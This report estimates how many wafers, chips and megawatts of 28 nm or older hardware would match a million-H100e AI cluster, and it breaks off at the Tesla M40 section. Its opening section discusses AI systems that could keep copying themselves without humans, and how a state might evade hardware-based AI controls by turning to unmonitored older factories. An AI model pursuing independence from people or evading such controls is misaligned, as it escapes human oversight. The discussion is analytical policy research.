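# How many wafers, chips and megawatts it would take to match a frontier AI cluster with 28-nanometre or older hardware

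## What has to be matched, and how it is counted

The largest AI models train and run on clusters of hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of those chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Factories using older methods are far more common. They make chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, with transistors that are larger and need more electricity per operation than those in a current AI chip. These older chips can do the same arithmetic, so enough of them could in principle match the computing capacity of a frontier AI cluster. Whether this is practical depends on how many wafers, chips and megawatts it would take.

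### Why anyone would fall back on old chips

Interest in this question comes partly from arguments about whether AI systems could survive without people. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, has proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough control over physical industry to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that, with hardware like today's, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, make wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for the chips. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years.

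The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gave a median of 50 years, partly because of doubts about chip factories. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart production, because so much of the craft is unwritten knowledge held by people who look after particular machines. Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

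A post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, takes the sceptical side further, arguing that an AI that killed the people who make its chips would probably doom itself. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, lasts about five to seven years, and a cutting-edge replacement needs one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. But factories that make 28 nm and older chips don't need the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and many more people know how to run them. If these older chips were good enough, the AI would still have to rebuild a supply chain, but a shorter one.

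Proposals to control AI through its hardware also need a boundary between the chip factories worth monitoring and the rest. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists watching for the construction of new advanced factories, inspecting existing ones, and shutting some down in a way that outsiders can verify by satellite or from their electricity use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have an international body monitor AI chips from fabrication through sale and installation, though it leaves the exact definition of a covered factory to an annex. An earlier essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, argued that global regulation of a few expensive, vulnerable chip factories could delay brain emulation. Under any of these schemes, a state that was shut out of the advanced factories, or was hiding from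 inspectors, would look first at the factories that weren't monitored.

### Wafers, dies and the names of nodes

A chip factory builds up patterned layers on wafers, thin discs of silicon now usually 300 mm across, and then saws each wafer into separate chips, called dies. Some dies have defects and fail their tests. The yield is the share that work.

A process node is the name of a manufacturing generation, such as 28 nm or 5 nm. According to IEEE Spectrum, the number once gave the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, until simple shrinking began to cause physical problems around 2000. Since then the numbers have kept falling but no longer correspond to any one dimension, so squaring 28/5 does not show how many more transistors a 5 nm chip holds. Engineers who want to compare actual dimensions use the contacted gate pitch, which is the spacing from one transistor's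 gate to the next, and the metal pitch, which is the spacing between neighbouring wires. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, Brian Cline of the chip designer Arm explains that multiplying the two gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can take up.

"Mature node" here means 28 nm or older. US regulations use the same cutoff for logic chips. The definition of *Legacy semiconductor* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations includes the "28-nanometer generation or older", and defines this as a gate length of 28 nm or more, which keeps the older meaning of the node number.

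To get from chips to wafers one needs to know how many dies fit on a disc. The usual approximation is

N ≈ πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S)

where d is the usable diameter of the wafer and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the disc by the area of a die. The second takes off the dies that the round edge would cut through. Take a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, the AI chip of 2022 that serves as the common yardstick. The outermost 3 mm of a wafer is unusable, which leaves a diameter of 294 mm and an area of about 67,900 square millimetres. Dividing by 800 gives 84.9. The edge correction is 923.6 / 40, or 23.1. That leaves about 62 dies.

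Dies this big waste more than a quarter of the wafer at its edge. For dies of 100 square millimetres, one-eighth the size, the same formula gives about 614 per wafer, nearly ten times as many.

Smaller dies also have higher yields. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of A square centimetres has none is e^(−DA). At one defect per ten square centimetres, 90% of 100-square-millimetre dies have no defects, compared with 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies. Designers make some defective dies usable by including spare circuits and switching off the broken ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts typical yields for AI chips at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with larger dies towards the bottom of that range.

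### Operations per second, and what they leave out

An accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, together with its board and memory. Its main rating is peak throughput, the most operations it can perform per second, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits. BF16 uses 16, which keeps the same range of magnitudes but loses most of the precision. The 8-bit formats are even less precise. Halving the bits roughly doubles the throughput, according to Epoch AI, and AI work has moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

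The unit for everything that follows is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI computes it by taking a chip's highest 8-bit rating and dividing by that of the H100, which is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. (Nvidia's own specification is twice as high, because it assumes a trick for matrices in which many of the entries are zero. Epoch AI takes the doubling out.)

Measuring performance at 8 bits puts old designs at a disadvantage. A hypothetical accelerator that manages 50 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and has no faster 8-bit mode would show the effect. It would take about 40 of them to make one H100e using the H100's 8-bit rating, but 20 using its 16-bit rating, which is half as high. Both counts are valid, but a comparison that mixes the two formats will be off by a factor of two.

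Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a workload achieves, and in real work it is always below 100%. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports utilisation of up to 40% at 16 bits and 35% at 8 bits for training runs on models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Moving to 8 bits therefore gave about 1.75 times as much useful work, although the rated peak doubled. Chips idle while they wait for data from one another, while slower chips catch up, and while technicians replace broken parts. A cluster of old chips would contain many more parts and connections, so assuming the same utilisation would be optimistic. If it reached 20% and the modern cluster reached 35%, it would need 1.75 times as much hardware as a comparison of peaks suggests.

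Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, also matters. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, and its peak arithmetic rate is roughly 590 operations for each byte read. Any job that does less arithmetic per byte leaves some of its circuits idle while data arrives from memory. A chatbot answering a single user is an extreme case. To produce each new word or piece of a word, the chip reads all of a simple model's parameters and does about two operations with each, or two operations per byte if the parameters are stored at 8 bits. Operators get round this by answering hundreds of users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. Where they can't, the H100's advantage over a chip with a much lower peak and decent memory bandwidth is far smaller than the peak ratings imply.

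Electricity also has two common measures. IT power is the most that the accelerators, servers, network and storage can draw. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. To convert IT power to facility power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies by about 1.2 for operators such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence about a site. Both measures describe capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

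### The largest sites in November 2026

In Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November 2026, the largest site by IT power is the one Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, follows with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. The order changes when the sites are ranked by computing capacity.

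| Cluster | IT power | H100e | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | about 1,270 W |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | about 850 W |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | about 810 W |
| 100,000 H100s (2024 design) | about 150 MW | 100,000 | about 1,500 W |

The last column divides the second by the third. New Carlisle does so much worse than the other two sites because it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The build-out record in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* equates nearly 500,000 of them to 300,000 H100e, or 0.6 each. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts about 440,000 Blackwell processors there, each worth about 2.5 H100e. Both kinds of chip come from TSMC's 3 nm or 5 nm families, yet New Carlisle needs 50% more power than Colossus 2 for the same peak performance. Chip design accounts for much of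 what people tend to attribute to the node, and the same will be true among old chips.

These are fairly loose estimates. Where Epoch AI knows the type and number of chips, it multiplies the number by the power each chip's server draws. Where it does not, it sometimes works back from the cooling equipment visible in satellite pictures, which is less reliable. It expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 MW. The factor for computing capacity is 1.3 at record-holding sites and 1.5 elsewhere. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's running directory lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, which would put it first in both power and computing capacity.

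The fourth row shows how fast the scale has changed. In June 2024, when Patel and Nishball described a cluster of 100,000 H100s, several companies were racing to build the first one. They put its IT power at about 150 MW. Each chip draws 700 W, and the rest of its server, including processors, network cards and power-supply losses, adds about 575 W per chip. Storage, switches and other shared equipment add roughly another tenth. The total is about 140 MW, close to their rounded figure, and the accelerators account for only half of that. An estimate for old hardware that counts only the chips will miss a similar share.

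Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Capacity has grown faster than power because chips now do more computation per watt.

### The target, and what it means to match it

The reference target is one million H100e, which is within the margin of error for all three of the big sites. This equals 1.98 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. At the efficiencies in the table, it needs between 810 and 1,270 MW of IT power, or between 1 and 1.5 GW for the whole facility, including cooling and losses.

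A target of one million H100e is easy to scale. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, but it projects 3.7 million H100e at Meta's Hyperion site by January 2028. Matching Hyperion would take 3.7 times as many wafers and megawatts as the one-million target. The frontier keeps growing, so a builder who needed five years to assemble a million H100e from old chips would finish well behind it.

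Matching the target can mean several things, and old hardware does better on some of them than on others. By default, this report compares peak operations, so a match requires enough old accelerators for their 8-bit ratings to add up to 1.98 × 10^21 operations per second. Manufacturers publish such ratings for nearly every accelerator, which makes the comparison easy to make and check. It also favours the old hardware, because it assumes that far more of the weaker chips can work together as well as a million H100s.

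One can instead match memory bandwidth, which is about 3.35 × 10^18 bytes per second for a million H100s. Bandwidth depends less on the logic chip's node, because the memory is on separate dies from separate factories, so a builder might attach modern memory to an old processor. But a builder cut off from advanced factories might well lack modern memory too. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor, comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

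The other two meanings depend on what the cluster is for. The goal may be one finished training run, which a slower machine can complete by running for longer, or it may be a certain number of models running at a useful speed, which could take far less than a million H100e. A data centre also need not be one machine. Epoch AI points out that the owner of the largest site may split it among many jobs, so the largest training cluster in the world could be smaller than the largest data centre.

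### How many leading-edge wafers the target contains

The natural comparison for a count of old chips is the silicon in a modern cluster of the same capacity. Epoch AI's method calculates the number of wafers by dividing the number of chips by the product of dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield. Packaging yield accounts for chips that fail when the manufacturer joins the processor to its memory, because a failure at that step ruins the processor.

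Each wafer holds 62 H100 dies, as worked out above, and Epoch AI gives packaging yields of 95–99% for this generation. With a die yield of 85% and a packaging yield of 99%, each wafer supplies 52 finished chips, so a million actual H100s need about 19,000 wafers. With yields of 50% for dies and 95% for packaging, they need about 34,000. Intermediate yields of 70% for dies and 97% for packaging give about 24,000.

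Reaching a million H100e takes somewhat less silicon with Blackwell chips than with H100s. At the ratio found in Colossus 2, it takes about 396,000 Blackwell chips. Each has two dies of roughly the H100's size, so the total is some 790,000 dies, or about 19,000 wafers at moderate yields.

The 24,000 wafers equal about three and a half days of output from the world's leading-edge factories, which Epoch AI estimates shipped about 640,000 wafers of the 5 nm family in the last quarter of 2025. Wafers are also a small part of the total cost. At $18,500 each, the median price Epoch AI uses for 4 nm wafers, those for the Blackwell version would cost about $350 million, while the capital cost of Colossus 2 is $32 billion per million H100e. A replacement could use many times as much silicon before wafers became its main expense, provided the rest of the machine did not grow in proportion.

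These counts cover only processor wafers. The memory requires additional silicon from different factories. At 80 gigabytes for each H100, the target includes 80 petabytes of memory.

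## Estimates from the way transistors scale

A million H100s contain about 24,000 wafers of TSMC's 5 nm-family silicon. The simplest way to estimate how many 28 nm wafers could replace them is to consider the same H100 design made with 28 nm transistors. The chip would have the same 80 billion transistors, wired the same way, but it would take up more silicon, run at a lower clock speed, and use more energy per operation. This is a good starting point because the calculation needs only a few published facts about the H100 and three ratios between the nodes: transistor density, switching delay (which limits clock speed), and energy per operation. Nobody would build exactly this chip, however, because a layout that suits 5 nm doesn't suit 28 nm.

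### Where the ratios come from

The textbook scaling rule greatly overestimates the power that 28 nm hardware would need, partly because node names no longer correspond to a physical dimension and partly because voltage stopped falling. The rule assumes that a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together by a factor of K, which raises density by K², cuts delay by K and cuts energy per operation by K³. Going by the node names, K is 5.6 for the step from 28 nm to 5 nm, so the newer chip should be 31 times as dense and 5.6 times as fast, and should use 1/176 as much energy per operation. Matching an H100 at 28 nm would then take more than 120 kilowatts.

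Engineers therefore use fitted scaling factors. In *Scaling equations for the accurate prediction of CMOS device performance*, Stillmaker and Baas (2017) simulated a standard test circuit, an inverter driving four others, at nodes from 180 nm to 7 nm. They used predictive transistor models for each node and supply voltages from the industry's roadmap. Their equations give delay and energy for a chosen node and voltage.

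Baas later co-wrote a rival method, *DeepScaleTool* (Sarangi and Baas, 2021), which fits curves to data points read off Intel's published charts of its own silicon and extrapolates to the missing nodes. Sarangi and Baas compared both methods with TSMC's reported figures for the step from 10 nm to 7 nm, which were 30–35% less area and 35% less power. *DeepScaleTool* gives reductions of 37% and 30%, while the older equations give 59% and 9%.

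The two methods differ most when the nodes are far apart. From 130 nm to 7 nm, the older equations estimate that a circuit's area shrinks by a factor of 110, while the newer tool estimates 755. Sarangi and Baas think their own figure is more accurate, but the increase in density between two real graphics chips is closer to the older estimate. Nvidia's NV40, a 130 nm chip from 2004, has about 0.73 million transistors per square millimetre, and the company's 7 nm A100 has 65.6 million, which is 90 times as many. Whole chips contain memory and interface circuits that shrink less than plain logic, and Intel's node names aren't equivalent to TSMC's. The safest densities for counting wafers are those of large chips that have been manufactured.

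For delay and energy there is a more convenient source. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM about AI chips made at 12 nm, gives factors for five nodes, all relative to 12 nm:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The article cites Stillmaker and Baas and a 2019 trade-press piece about Apple's processors for these numbers. Stillmaker and Baas's equations end at 7 nm, so the 5 nm and 3 nm columns presumably come from the trade-press piece, which is a weak source for the column that matters most here.

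### The H100 redrawn at 28 nm

The inputs come from Nvidia (2022). The H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres, and its faster version has a power limit of 700 W. The H100's clock runs about 1.3 times as fast as the A100's 1,410 MHz, which agrees with the roughly 1,850 MHz listed in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*.

AMD's Fiji, a graphics processor from 2015, was one of the densest large chips of the 28 nm era. It had 8.9 billion transistors on 596 square millimetres, or 14.9 million per square millimetre. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 5,360 square millimetres. This is 6.6 times the H100's actual area, well below the textbook's factor of 31.

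The older transistors also switch more slowly, so the same circuits perform fewer operations per second and the builder needs more of them to compensate. The table has no 28 nm column, but its 16 nm transistors are 2.45 times slower than its 5 nm ones (1.25 / 0.51), and the same ratio can be used for 28 nm as a first estimate. This understates how slow 28 nm transistors are, but the resulting clock of about 755 MHz is realistic, since Google's first AI chip, made at 28 nm, ran at 700 MHz, according to Hot Chips' *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Multiplying 5,360 square millimetres by 2.45 gives about 13,100 square millimetres of silicon per H100e.

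No factory can print a die that large, so the builder has to split it into smaller ones. One H100e takes about 16.4 dies of 800 square millimetres, so the reference target takes 16.4 million. At 62 dies to a wafer, that is 265,000 wafers if every die works, or 378,000 at a yield of 70%. Dies of 100 square millimetres waste less of each wafer. The target needs 131 million of them, which take about 238,000 wafers at 614 dies to a wafer and a 90% yield.

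A quarter of a million wafers is therefore a reasonable first estimate. That is about ten times as many as a million real H100s require, although the silicon area is 16 times as large. The drawback of using small dies is that 131 chips must work together to replace each H100.

Power depends on energy per operation, and the table offers one way to estimate how much more energy 28 nm hardware uses per operation than 5 nm hardware. Power at 16 nm is three times the 5 nm figure (1.29 / 0.43). If the table compares the same circuit at the same clock, energy per operation is also three times as high. Going from 28 nm to 16 nm is roughly one more generation, and TSMC's 35% saving between 10 nm and 7 nm suggests a factor of about 1 / 0.65, or 1.54, per generation. Multiplying the two factors gives about 4.6 times as much energy per operation at 28 nm as at 5 nm.

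The other estimate starts with a comparison of the energy used by individual operations in Google's work on its AI chips. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reports that this energy fell by an average factor of 2.6 between 45 nm and 7 nm. The table gives a further factor of 1.4 from 7 nm to 5 nm, for a total of 3.7. The ratio from 28 nm should be lower, since the total is measured from 45 nm.

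If we take a factor of 4 as a compromise, the redrawn chips would draw about 2,800 W per H100e, compared with 700 W for the original. The target would then need about 2.8 gigawatts for its accelerators, excluding servers, networking and cooling.

The heat would be easy to remove. Those 2,800 W are spread over 13,100 square millimetres, or about 0.2 W per square millimetre, which is about a quarter of the H100's figure. A 100-square-millimetre die would give off about 21 W. The builder therefore has some room to raise the clock speed, which would reduce the number of wafers needed but use more electricity.

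### The same exercise at 65 nm and 130 nm

The same steps work for older nodes, but the inputs are rougher. Nvidia's GT200, a 65 nm chip from 2008, has 2.43 million transistors per square millimetre, and the density at 130 nm comes from the NV40. The table below scales delay from the 28 nm result using the textbook rule that delay is proportional to feature size. It also scales energy in proportion to feature size, on the assumption that voltage stays constant. The energy needed to switch a circuit is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance shrinks with feature size, so at constant voltage energy falls by a factor of K instead of K³.

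| Node | Transistors per mm² | Clock | Silicon per H100e | Wafers for the target | Wafers if the clock stayed at 1,850 MHz | Accelerator power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 14.9 million | 755 MHz | 13,100 mm² | 240,000 | 97,000 | 2.8 kW |
| 65 nm | 2.43 million | 325 MHz | 187,000 mm² | 3.4 million | 600,000 | 6.5 kW |
| 130 nm | 0.73 million | 163 MHz | 1,250,000 mm² | 23 million | 2 million | 13 kW |

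The wafer counts assume 100-square-millimetre dies, a 90% yield and 300 mm wafers. Many 130 nm factories use 200 mm wafers, which have less than half the area, so the wafer count in the last row would more than double in such a factory.

The textbook scaling rule gives about 23 whole 130 nm wafers to equal a single H100, which is probably too high. Sarangi and Baas found that from 130 nm onwards delay improved by less than the rule predicts, mainly because the wires between transistors didn't speed up to match. Old chips are therefore less far behind in clock speed than the rule implies. The sixth column removes the clock penalty altogether, which gives a lower bound. The true figures lie between the two wafer columns, but these differ by a factor of ten at 130 nm, so the method can establish little that far from its starting point.

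The power column, by contrast, is too low. Chips at 130 nm ran at around 1.2 volts and 28 nm chips at closer to 1 volt. Energy scales with the square of voltage, so the power figure in the last row should be about 50% higher.

Even with errors of that size, the amount of silicon needed clearly grows much faster than the power needed as the process gets older. Going from 28 nm to 130 nm multiplies the number of wafers by about 20 on the lower estimate and 95 on the higher one, while power rises by a factor of five to seven. A builder forced back to 65 nm or 130 nm would probably run short of wafers before electricity.

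### A 12 nm design that rivals the H100 in simulation

*Defying Moore* argues that the node matters much less than such figures suggest. Its main result is that a specialised 12 nm chip can match Nvidia's 5 nm H100 on deep-learning tasks. If that also held at 28 nm, the estimate of a quarter of a million wafers would be far too high.

The study has two parts. One isolates the effect of the node by dividing a program's running time into work limited by arithmetic, work limited by memory bandwidth, and work limited by latency, meaning delays that neither more arithmetic nor more bandwidth would cure. Each portion speeds up by its own factor:

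speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Each r is a share of the running time and each s is the speedup of that share. The subscripts stand for bandwidth, compute and latency. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry in the same area and runs it 2.165 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. The study sets s_bw to 1, on the grounds that a 12 nm chip can use the same memory as a 3 nm one. For the latency speedup, it tries several powers of the gain in area, including the square root.

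Suppose arithmetic takes 64% of the running time and latency takes 10%, the shares that the study uses for language models. The remaining 26% is limited by bandwidth and doesn't speed up. Arithmetic shrinks to 4.4% of the original running time, and latency, which improves with the square root, shrinks to 3.9%. The new total is 34% of the original time, a speedup of 2.9. The same calculation from 12 nm to 5 nm gives a speedup of 2.6.

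So the small gap comes largely from the fixed bandwidth. The formula also calls for the share on the 12 nm chip, but the study calculated the 64% for a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100. This mismatch makes little difference for the language model BERT. On Nvidia's V100, a real 12 nm chip, the study measured 72% arithmetic, 25% bandwidth and 3% latency for BERT, which gives a speedup of 3.2. But a job with 95% arithmetic and 5% bandwidth would speed up nearly ninefold. Whether the node matters depends heavily on the job, and BERT is tiny compared with the models that fill a cluster of a million H100e.

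The study checked the formula by predicting how much faster the A100 runs than the V100. The predicted speedup was 2.3 times for BERT, against a measured 2.1, and 1.8 times for a recommendation model, against a measured 1.2. These results support the way the formula combines the shares, but they don't test the node table, because the predictions used the two chips' actual peak speeds and bandwidths.

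The other part of the study describes Galileo, a chip design that nobody has manufactured. It is a grid of small, simple processor cores, each with its own slice of memory, which send data directly to the cores that will need it next. A graphics processor spends more area and energy moving numbers in and out of storage. The study estimated Galileo's performance by running recordings of the operations in real AI programs through a model of the chip. It estimated area and power with standard modelling tools, using Stillmaker and Baas's equations to convert component data to 12 nm.

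The study compared two versions with Nvidia's chips on MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks. The smaller, with a die of 498 square millimetres, had about the same peak throughput as the A100 but averaged 2.5 times its speed at running models and 2.2 times at training them. The larger, with a die of 830 square millimetres, the biggest a factory can print, had a lower peak throughput than the H100 (1,180 trillion 8-bit operations per second against 1,513 trillion). Overall, it was still 1.4 times as fast at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them, because it kept more of its circuits busy. It was slower at training BERT because the H100 switches automatically to 8-bit numbers. According to the study, a 12 nm chip could do this too.

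This comparison uses the 350 W H100 card that plugs into an ordinary server, but the H100e is defined by the faster 700 W version. The larger Galileo's peak performance is 0.6 H100e, so it needs about 1,390 square millimetres and 590 W per H100e.

An H100 redesigned on paper at 12 nm would need about 6,060 square millimetres, assuming the V100's density and the table's delay. That is over four times Galileo's area. Most of the gap comes from clock speed. Galileo runs at 2.4 GHz, whereas dividing the H100's clock by the table's delay ratio gives 0.94 GHz. The remaining factor of 1.7 matches the area saving that the study attributes to specialisation.

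The 2.4 GHz clock speed is hard to accept because the study bases its clock speeds on a published Arm design for a general-purpose processor, and Nvidia's 12 nm V100 reached only 1.53 GHz, according to Wccftech. Extending Galileo to 28 nm with the same adjustments for density and delay gives about 3,000 square millimetres per H100e, or 55,000 wafers for the target. This estimate also requires a 28 nm chip to run at 1.9 GHz, nearly three times the clock speed of Google's 28 nm chip.

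Memory is the other obstacle. The study's argument depends on giving the old chip the same memory bandwidth as the new one, and its evidence that this is possible is that the necessary interfaces exist at 16 nm. Extending its formula to 28 nm suggests that an H100-sized die would run the study's typical language model about 4.6 times slower than a 5 nm die, a much smaller gap than the factor of 16 in peak throughput. But each 28 nm die would need as much memory bandwidth as a full H100, so matching a million H100s would take 4.6 million dies and 4.6 times as much high-bandwidth memory as the H100s use, which the builder may be unable to obtain. The larger Galileo also already fills the biggest printable die. At 28 nm the same circuits would cover more than 1,400 square millimetres, and the builder would have to divide them between two dies.

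The study's finding about design does carry over. Its many variants of Galileo, all at the same node, differed by up to five times in throughput per square millimetre and up to six times in energy per operation, which is as large as many of the gaps between nodes.

### Which way the errors push

The redesign on paper probably overstates the silicon needed, partly because it assumes too slow a clock. Engineers stopped lowering the supply voltage much because transistors that switch at a lower voltage also leak more current when they are off. Since then, engineers have had to choose whether to use better transistors for speed or for saving power, and in AI chips they have mostly chosen to save power. The table lists 5 nm transistors as 1.96 times as fast as 12 nm ones, yet the H100's clock is only 1.2 times as fast as the V100's. If the table overstates the speed gap at 28 nm by the same factor,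 the redesigned chip could run at about 1.2 GHz and would need only 8,100 square millimetres per H100e.

The extra speed might use more electricity, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and 10% more voltage means 21% more energy per operation. In Nvidia's own tests on a mix of applications, the 350 W H100 card delivered 65% of the performance of the 700 W version. The scarcer electricity is relative to wafers, the more slowly a builder would run old chips.

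On-chip memory shrinks less than logic, so applying a logic factor to a whole chip overstates how far behind an old node is. The table's area factors imply that 5 nm chips are 5.3 times as dense as 16 nm ones, but the H100 is only 3.9 times as dense as Nvidia's 16 nm P100. Using the density of a real 28 nm chip avoids most of this error. The remaining error is small because the H100's main caches and registers hold about 116 megabytes, which at six transistors per bit takes only about 7% of its 80 billion transistors. Splitting the chip adds an error in the opposite direction, because each of the 131 small dies needs its own copy of some of the data, which increases the total memory required.

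Energy use has improved just as unevenly. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), the blogger kevins981's notes on Google's paper, breaks down the gains between 45 nm and 7 nm. The energy needed for multiplication fell by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2, but the energy for reading on-chip memory fell by only 1.3 to 2.4, and for moving a signal a given distance along a wire by less than 2. Taken alone, these figures suggest that a factor of 4 for the whole chip somewhat overstates the disadvantage of 28 nm.

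But a signal crossing the redrawn H100 travels about four times as far, because the chip has 16 times the area. If each millimetre of wire also uses up to twice as much energy, long-distance traffic could use up to eight times as much as on the original. Sinha, Cline and colleagues warned in *Design benchmarking to 7nm with FinFET predictive technology models*, before these nodes existed, that wires would matter so much that simple extrapolation could go badly wrong. They were writing about newer nodes, but the warning also applies to extrapolating back to older ones.

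Much of that traffic would also have to pass between dies, which takes more energy than moving within one. The factor of 4 leaves this out, so it understates the power. Smaller dies save wafers, but they use more energy for communication and so make the error larger.

External memory could also add to the power needed, unless the builder can buy modern high-bandwidth memory. In that case memory power barely changes, since *Defying Moore* allows 6 W per stack and the H100 has five stacks. Without it, memory would use much more power. The same breakdown shows external memory becoming 6.3 times more efficient between the 45 nm and 7 nm eras, thanks to high-bandwidth memory, which is a larger gain than for any kind of arithmetic.

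The largest error comes from assuming that a 28 nm chip would copy the H100. Nvidia's chip includes circuits for high-precision scientific computing and other work that a dedicated AI chip could leave out. Google's chips pass numbers through a large grid of multipliers, so that each number fetched from memory is used in more than a hundred operations. In *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), Norman Jouppi, who led the design of the first of these chips, credits this arrangement with cutting the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold compared with a general-purpose processor. The H100 also has matrix circuits, so the saving compared with it would be much smaller. If specialisation reduces area by a factor of 1.7 at 28 nm, as *Defying Moore* estimates it does at 12 nm, the first-pass figure of 13,100 square millimetres falls to 7,700. With the faster 1.2 GHz clock as well, it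 falls to about 4,800, and the target needs fewer than 90,000 wafers.

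## Estimates from accelerators built at 28 nanometres

The scaling estimates put the reference target at between 90,000 and 240,000 wafers of 28 nm silicon, but they describe chips that nobody has made. Two real 28 nm accelerators from 2015 give firmer figures. Matching the target's peak operations would take about 160,000 wafers of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) or 2.5 million wafers of Nvidia's Tesla M40. Chip design therefore affects the wafer count more than most of the uncertainties about the node do.

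### Google's first TPU

Google considered building chips for neural networks as early as 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run almost free on spare capacity in its data centres. That changed in 2013, when Google projected that it would have to double its computing capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Jouppi, Young and colleagues report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that the company designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months. The chip only does inference, which means running models already trained on other hardware.

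Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying lists of inputs by tables of weights, which are the model's parameters. The TPU does this in a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell first loads and holds one 8-bit weight. The inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right on each clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. Once the grid is full, 256 sums leave the bottom on every tick.

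The chip therefore uses each input it reads for 256 multiplications, which saves much of the electricity that reading on-chip memory would take. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) explains that engineers call the grid a systolic array because data moves through it in waves, much as the heart pumps blood.

The grid has 65,536 cells, each doing one multiplication and one addition 700 million times a second, for a total of 92 trillion operations per second. The H100's rating is 1,979 trillion, so it takes 21.5 TPUs to match one H100e and 21.5 million to match the reference target. The TPU handles only integers, but the comparison is fair because the University of Tübingen lists the same H100 rating for 8-bit integers as for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of current TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly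 800,000 chips and 2 million H100e, so each current TPU equals more than 50 of the first ones.

Google has never published the exact size of the die. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018) gives it as less than 331 square millimetres, half the size of an Intel server processor of the time. At 331 square millimetres, 169 dies fit on a wafer. A yield of 80% leaves 135 good ones, so 21.5 million TPUs need about 160,000 wafers. At the defect rate used earlier, one per ten square centimetres, the yield would be 72% and the TPUs would need 177,000 wafers. Both wafer counts may be slightly high, because the real die is smaller.

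Each TPU has a rated limit of 75 W but draws about 40 W when busy. The chips needed to match the target would have a combined limit of 1.6 GW and draw about 0.9 GW. TPUs also need a server to feed them data. Google put four in a server with two Intel processors, and the processors used more power than the TPUs. The whole server drew 384 W when busy, which comes to 2.1 GW for the target.

A cluster running near its peak would use somewhat more. On one demanding program, which reached 86 of the possible 92 trillion operations per second, each TPU and its share of the server drew 118 W. At that rate, matching the target would take 2.5 GW. The builder would also have to provide enough power for every server to draw its rated maximum of 861 W, which comes to 4.6 GW. The 4.6 GW should be compared with the roughly 1 GW of IT power at the largest sites of 2026, because both are maximums.

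### Nvidia's Tesla M40

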